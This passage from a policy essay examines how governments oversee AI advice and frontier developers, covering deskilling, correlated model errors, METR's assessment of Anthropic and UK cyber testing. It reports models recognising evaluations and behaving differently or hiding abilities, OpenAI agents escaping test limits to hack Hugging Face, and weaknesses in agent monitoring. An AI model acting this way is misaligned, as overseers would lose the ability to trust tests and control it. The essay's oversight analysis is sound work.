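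Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* invited views in January 2025 and proposed to limit any change to evidence generated by software, including AI, so that the rule would not also cover every text message and email. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back Section 69. Her revised proposal the next month would have abolished the presumption but required the court to be satisfied that a computer was reliable only where somebody could reasonably challenge its reliability.

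The revised version would not have slowed down every trial, but, as Baroness Kidron said in the debate, people who cannot examine a system might still be unable to show why they doubt it. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, told the House that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols and that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He said criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to deal with the problem through court rules, according to Parallel Parliament.

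The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for consultation with the peers on 1 May 2026. Its *Minutes* (2026) also record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Its *Agenda* (2026) described the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is much narrower than abolishing the presumption. The amendments the committee made the following month, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, contain nothing about computer evidence.

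### A risk score and a harsh rule

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a discriminatory model, but much of the damage to families came from decisions that the model did not make.

From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to estimate how likely a new one was to be wrong. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not judge whether the suspicion was sensible. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

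The model selected whom to check, but it did not determine whether a family had committed fraud, how much the family had to repay or whether the family could pay in instalments.

Officials made other discriminatory choices without the model. The data protection authority found that they had used applicants' nationality in investigations of organised fraud, and that the tax authority had kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted. Some of the worst cases began with suspicions about a childcare agency. In one investigation in 2014, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same agency. The officials had not yet established whether each family had done anything wrong.

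Small mistakes then became enormous debts because of how officials and judges interpreted the law. If a family received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €400 of its own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed proportionate repayment. Officials could also refuse a family an ordinary payment plan if they decided that the family had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

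The model made the harm more discriminatory, while the law and the officials who applied it made the harm severe. A perfectly accurate model that ignored nationality would still have sent staff to families with missing receipts, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined those families. If the authority had kept the discriminatory model but demanded only the €400, foreign families would still have faced unfair suspicion, but far fewer people would have lost their homes or fallen deeply into debt.

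People who understood the rules well warned the tax authority. In 2017 one of its own lawyers advised that it had treated the 300 families wrongly and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same investigation. The authority did not act on the lawyer's advice, and parliament learned of the advice only years later. The scandal eventually harmed tens of thousands of families, brought down the government in January 2021 and left the state owing billions of euros in compensation.

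The authority removed nationality from the model in 2018 and later stopped using the model. The government has since created a public register of algorithms, which would have helped outsiders ask about the nationality input. But it would not have listed the all-or-nothing rule, because the rule was an interpretation of a statute.

### What the cases share, and how AI advice differs

In all four cases, somebody close to the decisions had the knowledge the authority needed. Banks set interest rates that reflected the real risk, Boeing had its simulator results, Fujitsu had its error log and the Dutch tax authority had its own lawyer's advice. The people with this knowledge usually had something to lose by passing it on, or passed it on to managers who did. The authorities needed better access to facts more than greater technical ability. The closest parallel in AI is a regulator that relies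 on a frontier developer's own safety reports, since the developer chooses most of the tests and knows about results it has not published.

The parallel is much weaker for a minister who asks an AI system for a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, there may be no engineer who knows and no log that records the error. In that case, protecting whistleblowers or forcing companies to disclose documents would not help.

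Some problems were also visible only across many decisions. A single loan default, missing sum at a post office or unpaid childcare bill has many possible explanations. German loan data and British conviction figures became informative only when somebody collected them. AI advice could be easier to study this way because a government can record every answer its officials receive, but totals are little help in judging decisions as rare as invasions.

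The output floor, similarly, protects the public from bad models only because regulators can calculate a second, cruder measure of risk themselves. A ministry can copy this where it has a simple rule of its own, for example by refusing to let an AI system cut a flood-defence budget more than a quarter below the standard engineering estimate. But it has no standard estimate of how a foreign army will respond.

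Neither these four cases nor the reported failures of AI advice can be used to estimate how often such reliance goes wrong. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

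## Which failures does AI advice add to those of human experts?

In most of those cases, somebody outside the company could have understood the problem if they had seen the evidence. AI advice can make it harder to find such a person. Staff who rely on a system may lose the skill to check it, and a second system may repeat the first one's mistake. If the advice turns out badly, there may be nobody to hold accountable. Several safeguards may also fail at once because they all depend on the same missing ability to evaluate the advice.

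Human experts cause versions of all these problems, so the question is how much AI adds.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that began using software to point out possible growths in the bowel during some examinations but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the software.

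The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. They still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, so regular practice apparently didn't protect them.

The result is harder to interpret because the detection rate with the software on was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed by themselves a few months earlier. Their skills may have fallen so far that the software could not make up for it. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination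 did not change.

If the doctors did lose skill, a manager looking only at the clinics' later figures would have missed it. Those figures were 25.3 per cent with the software and 22.4 per cent without it, so the manager would have concluded that the software was helping. An agency could make the same mistake if it compares an AI system with staff who have come to depend on it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before that period and 30.0 per cent after it. The results are statistically compatible with a fall of about four percentage points, but a lasting loss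 as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. That is less reassuring for an official whose job is to check a system while using it every day than for a hospital that might have to give up its software.

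*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better work later, although it studied only six doctors. We can only guess whether treasury analysts' judgment would decline as doctors' skills might. Ministries also seldom have a performance measure like the adenoma detection rate, so they might not notice a decline.

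An agency can lose its expertise even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose it has 100 analysts who each stay for 25 years, so four leave every year and four trainees replace them. Then an AI system takes over the trainees' routine work, and the agency stops hiring. After ten years it has only 60 analysts, but at first it seems to be getting better because their average experience has risen from 12.5 years to 17.5.

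In year 15 the agency discovers that the system's advice has been poor and starts training people again. If it takes eight years to learn to judge the system's work, the first trainees will be ready in year 23, when only eight of the original analysts remain. Until then the agency may have to keep using a system it no longer trusts, because it will struggle to tell whether a rival system is any better. It will also struggle to do the work by hand if the supplier withdraws.

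Governments that hand work to consultants run a similar risk, but they can usually hire people back from the consulting firms. That would not work if the firms had stopped training juniors for the same reason.

Some lost skills don't matter. Few officials can extract a square root by hand, for example, but calculators are reliable and easy to check. Where advice is neither reliable nor easy to check, an agency could pay a small group to work through a sample of cases without AI. This would preserve the skill and provide a fair comparison for the system. The Polish result suggests that the group should not use the system in its other work either.

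### Correlated error

An agency without its own analysts might ask several AI systems and trust whatever they agree on. This works well only if the systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. If an agency buys the two best systems on the market, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it expects.

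Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, among similar tasks. In the main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. For *k* models with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes is

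*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Three models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

Suppose a minister thinks yes and no equally likely, then asks three systems that are each right 80 per cent of the time, and all three answer yes. If their errors are independent, the minister should be 98.5 per cent confident. Now suppose the systems act as one system in 39 per cent of cases and err independently in the rest, which makes the correlation 0.39. All three will then be right in 62.4 per cent of cases and all three wrong in 8.3 per cent, so the minister should be only about 88 per cent confident. That compares with 80 per cent after consulting one system and 94 per cent after two independent systems agree. The three systems will also be unanimously wrong about ten times as often as three independent ones.

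In Kohli's test, the panel was still right more often when it was unanimous (90.9 per cent of the time) than it was overall (72.0 per cent). Some of the shared errors may not have been errors, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to government work, in which 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 per cent. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. For nearly every question, at least one model chose the right answer, but the votes did not show which one.

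Here too, some of the shared mistakes came from problems with the questions. Of the five questions that every model missed, one required a document the models had not seen, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine.

Choosing a second system from a different maker may help less than choosing a more accurate one. If two systems each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is

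*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each system accepts 20 per cent of false claims (*p*) and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Reducing *ρ* to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, while halving *p* instead lowers it to 4.2 per cent. The correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. The paper measured the models' judgments from their internal activity. By one method, mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By another, it increased the share from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

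Models that share errors can also make the same mistake about a person at several offices. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with almost none when the firms ranked people at random. Some of them may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low will have trouble finding a firm whose model doesn't, and the same could happen to someone applying to several public agencies.

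Human experts also share mistakes, especially if they had the same teachers or read the same reports. Agreement between models can become more useful if their errors diverge. In the mathematical model presented in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus then grows more accurate, although some shared errors remain that no amount of agreement can reveal. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models presumably make fewer mistakes, but the pattern Kim and colleagues found suggests they will often make the same ones as each other.

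### Displaced responsibility

When advice goes wrong, blame can fall on someone who could have done little to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

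One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators still got much of the blame.

Officials who must approve advice they can't evaluate may be blamed for mistakes that other people had more power to prevent. If an officer approves bombing targets at the pace of the first day of the Iran war and one turns out to be a clinic, the officer's name is on the approval, though the people who set the pace may have had far more control over whether anybody would notice the clinic.

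AI advice may also leave nobody to take the blame for a mistake. Suppose a ministry wrongly stops a disabled man's benefits on the advice of an AI system. The caseworker followed the recommendation, as office procedure required. The manager used a system that the ministry had approved, and the ministry relied on the developer's tests. The developer's contract requires a person to review each recommendation, which the caseworker did. Everyone involved can truthfully say that the system advised the decision, and the man can't find anyone who accepts responsibility for the mistake.

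Bureaucracies managed advice that officials could not evaluate long before AI. But a committee can question a human expert, who may also lose a job or a licence. A chatbot will explain its advice on request, but it writes the explanation afresh and may not describe what produced the original answer. Rost noted that legislatures hold central banks to account partly through the appointment of their leaders, which has no equivalent when the adviser isn't a person. An agency can cancel an AI company's contract, but this punishes the company rather than the AI.

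Blame can also lead officials to follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose an official expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding the system as for wrongly following it. If they care only about avoiding blame, they will override the system only when they are more than 75 per cent sure that it is wrong, so they will follow it even when they are 60 per cent sure that it is wrong.

Governments can avoid much of this by deciding in advance who is responsible. Ministers already answer to parliament for mistakes by staff they have never met, and a log of AI advice may be a better record than anyone's memory of a meeting. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee to Australia without the government having to prove which sentences the chatbot had written. But the government got that agreement because a researcher could show that the references were false. Naming a responsible person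 achieves much less when nobody can show that the advice was bad.

### Checks that fail together

Governments rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose an auditor, a parliamentary committee and a court each catch 60 per cent of unsafe AI systems. If they succeed or fail independently, only 6.4 per cent get past all three. But if all three can act only when outsiders can understand the developer's test results, and outsiders can do so for 60 per cent of unsafe systems, then 40 per cent get past all three.

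Rost developed this idea in two papers in 2026, using six criteria for judging whether an arrangement for governing AI is acceptable:

- *Legitimacy*: the people bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them.
- *Accountability*: the body meets Bovens's three conditions of openness, justification and consequences.
- *Corrigibility*: outsiders can correct, restrict or stop the system.
- *Non-domination*: the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
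- *Subsidiarity*: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well.
- *Resilience*: one failure does not bring down the whole arrangement.

In the first paper, on a hypothetical superintelligence, Rost argued that the criteria of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they can't follow, a committee can't judge performance it doesn't understand, and people can't contest a decision if they can't tell what is wrong with it. With a central bank, a weakness in one check need not undermine the others. Even if the bank is secretive about its reasoning, legislators and their economists can still see whether it has met its inflation target, question its leaders and eventually replace them.

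This argument may be circular. The criteria come from theories that assume people can understand those who govern them, so a system that nobody can understand is bound to fail them. Rost replied that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but a superintelligence still fails them mostly because it is defined as something nobody can understand.

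In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) then rated six existing arrangements. The table lists them roughly in order of how far the AI's abilities exceed the overseer's. Nuclear inspection is included only for comparison, because people often propose it as a model for AI. The first three columns show the criteria that Rost expected to fail together.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination | Corrigibility | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
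|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US approval of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
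| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Strained | Failing |

Medical device oversight does best, largely because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls and its reviewers can still assess most of the devices. The British institute fails on corrigibility because it can't make a company change or delay a model. Under the voluntary commitments, companies write the rules and decide whether they have followed them.

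The ratings only weakly support the idea that checks fail together because overseers can't understand the system. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail for the voluntary commitments. But all three are also strained for sentencing software, which Rost says any trained reviewer could understand if the owner disclosed how it worked. And the British institute gets an adequate rating for accountability even though it tests some of the most capable systems.

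Rost acknowledged other weaknesses. One person designed the framework, produced all 36 ratings and considered three of them borderline. The most capable systems also come under the weakest arrangement, so six cases can't show whether the systems' capability or bad design explains the poor ratings. Without the voluntary commitments and the nuclear comparison, the remaining four cases have three, one, three and four strained or failing ratings, which is hardly a trend. Ordering the arrangements by the age of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well. Rost therefore offered the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

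According to the same paper, disclosure works when the only obstacle is a company's secrecy, as with the sentencing software. It works only partly when there is too much to review, as with the more than 1,250 AI devices the FDA has authorised, or when standards bodies have turned a word such as "fairness" into technical rules without democratic debate.

Disclosure does not help when there is no way to measure what matters. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but a test that finds no dangerous ability in an AI model does not prove that the model lacks one. Disclosure also fails when a model recognises a test and behaves differently, or when a company sets, runs and marks its own tests. The last problem seems easier to fix than Rost's classification suggests, since a law could create an outside examiner, though the examiner would still have to be competent.

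Rost also argued that Goldman's ways of choosing between experts stop working for the most capable AI, because it has no community of comparable experts. This seems too strong, since rival companies' models can find errors in one another's advice, although their shared mistakes make this less useful than criticism from independent experts.

The best reply to the claim of joint failure is that some checks require little understanding of the system. As Rost pointed out, a regulator can order a company to switch a system off without knowing how it works. The FDA also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance how a device may change, and reviews any change outside those limits. But a regulator needs a reason to order a shutdown. The 737 MAX crashes and the rise in Post Office convictions were signs of trouble that officials could recognize without technical knowledge, but by the time they appeared,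 people had already died or gone to prison.

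## How can regulators supervise AI developers who know more than they do?

A regulator who wants to stop an unsafe AI model before it hurts anybody needs information that the public doesn't have yet. The regulator can get it from five main sources, and the developer controls most of the evidence in three of them.

| Source | What a regulator can learn | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own report | Test results, internal mistakes and the company's reasoning, including for unreleased models | The developer, which decides what to test and what to publish |
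| An outside evaluator | Whether the company's claims fit its internal data | The developer, which grants access and may redact, though the evaluator reaches its own conclusions |
| The government's own tests | What a model can do on tasks the government chose | The government, once it has the model, which it may need the developer to supply |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong in practice | The developer, unless somebody outside noticed |
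| Whistleblowers | What the company knows and has not disclosed | The employee, who may have seen only part of it |

Developers' own reports can be surprisingly frank. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. A regulator who has only the report must make the same assumption. Even an honest company could not have reported the classifier gap before noticing it.

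### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

One way to test a company's account is to send outside researchers into the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Regulators need to know this because a developer whose models help build their successors may produce new models faster than a government can test them.

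METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute, the computing power used to build a model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) noted that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

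Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Most of the evidence outsiders can examine comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

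METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this means it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

The scores of unreleased models showed that the pace of AI progress had changed, but a regulator who watched only public releases could easily have missed it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

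### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the text, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, added that they also covered METR's reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

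Readers therefore have to defer to METR, much as Hardwig's minister defers to the engineer who inspected the dam. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Regulators do have some evidence about METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thought that rules like those for accountants would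 probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic.

The main finding is weak evidence for or against this criticism. A doubling in the pace of research may worry the public, but it could please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR published the finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is better evidence of independence.

Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, set out the company's position in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, and that the company could not give it even to the committee. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that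 Anthropic continues to assess.

The company's two reasons for secrecy support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. The safety reason deserves some weight, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make it harder for regulators to keep up.

Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. That decision is harder to defend, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to skip a subject. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so we can't infer that the answer was embarrassing.

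The terms of access were even more restrictive earlier in the autumn. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's (2026) summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, the company could veto publication of a review, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it had redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

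Outside evaluators may also come to depend more on the developer as models improve. In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. METR's September evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own.

### The August risk report

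In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version it gave METR was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

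The public statement was consistent with the company's best guess, but it gave readers little indication that the estimate was so close to two. This mattered because two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

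In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

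Anthropic defined the threshold and decided when it had been met. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

METR could sometimes find faults without relying on secret data. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. A competent civil servant could learn to check how many people answered a survey and what they were asked.

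### What government testers can do

A government can run its own tests instead of relying on those the company chooses. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into this cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, without human help in every run they completed.

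The network was hardened, and its builders had planted no weaknesses, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both new models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

The tests made the attack easier than it might be in practice, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the results are much better evidence than a company's statement about its own model, because the institute built the network and could see whether a model had taken it over.

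A failed attack would have been weaker evidence, because a model can't fake breaking into a network but might hide its ability to do so. This becomes a serious problem if the model can tell when somebody is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that year that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test.

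Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model will deceive its users. A test catches 80 per cent of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the regulator's estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. But suppose a deceptive model recognises the test 75 per cent of the time and then behaves honestly. The test will then catch only 20 per cent of deceptive models, so a pass should lower the estimate only to about 8 per cent. Running the same test ten more times may barely change that estimate, because a model that recognised the test once will probably recognise it again.

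Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. A model may attack a simulated network because it can tell that nobody will get hurt. The institute's result is therefore strong evidence about what the two models can do, but weaker evidence about what they would do in a real company's network.

### What governments can require

The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, which makes it one of the better-equipped government testers. Its main weakness, reflected in Rost's ratings, is that it can't make a company delay or change a model. Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, told the Commons business committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit it to any of them.

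The European Union has much stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require changes or order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

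The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs closer supervision, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If models keep improving for other reasons, a compute threshold will become a worse guide to which ones are dangerous. The Act partly allows for this by creating a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model whatever its size.

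But the panel's members are part-time advisers who may not see much that the public can't. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the office would have trouble supervising a model that an American company used only in its own laboratory.

The US government has shown that it can keep an AI model off the market, but it has said little about how it decides when to do so. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release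 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to agree to voluntary requests. But export controls govern who may receive a technology and don't set a safety standard for developers to meet. In early November, The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not release details of its AI testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government has enough qualified testers, or whether anything about the two Anthropic models changed in June.

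A framework that begins thirty days before release may also start too late. Anthropic's staff were already using the unreleased models whose scores METR studied, and the framework gives the government no view of what such models do before the thirty days begin.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government before anyone else. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

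Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to those standards faster. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*).

The public has seen even less of the evidence here than in METR's assessment. But a government can check a cryptographic attack without trusting the company that found it. Suppose a company says it can work out the secret keys of an encryption system. An agency can create a new key pair and give the company only the public key. If the company sends back the secret key, a clerk can confirm it in seconds by using it to decrypt a message.

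Many weaknesses only reduce the work needed to break a system. The agency can test these by trying the method on small keys, while its mathematicians work out how much computing it would take to break a full-sized one. The British agency is part of GCHQ, an intelligence service that has employed cryptographers for decades, so it does not depend on AI companies to check proofs about encryption.

Nobody can test in the same way whether AI caused 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, because even a regulator with all the redacted material would have to estimate how fast the company would have improved without AI. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

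The companies' reassurance about the cryptographic weaknesses is also harder to confirm than the weaknesses themselves, because the threat depends partly on how soon a hostile government finds them. Two companies had already made such discoveries separately. Governments also needed the companies to volunteer the warning, since an inspector would have had no reason to ask if both had kept quiet.

### Incidents and insiders

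Some events are hard for a company to conceal. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether those rules were adequate.

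The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These rules matter most when an incident has no outside victim to report it.

A company can't report incidents it fails to notice. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected production. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. If one developer reports 40 incidents a year and another reports two, the second may be safer or may have worse monitoring. A regulator who punishes the first for its higher total will encourage both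 to monitor less carefully.

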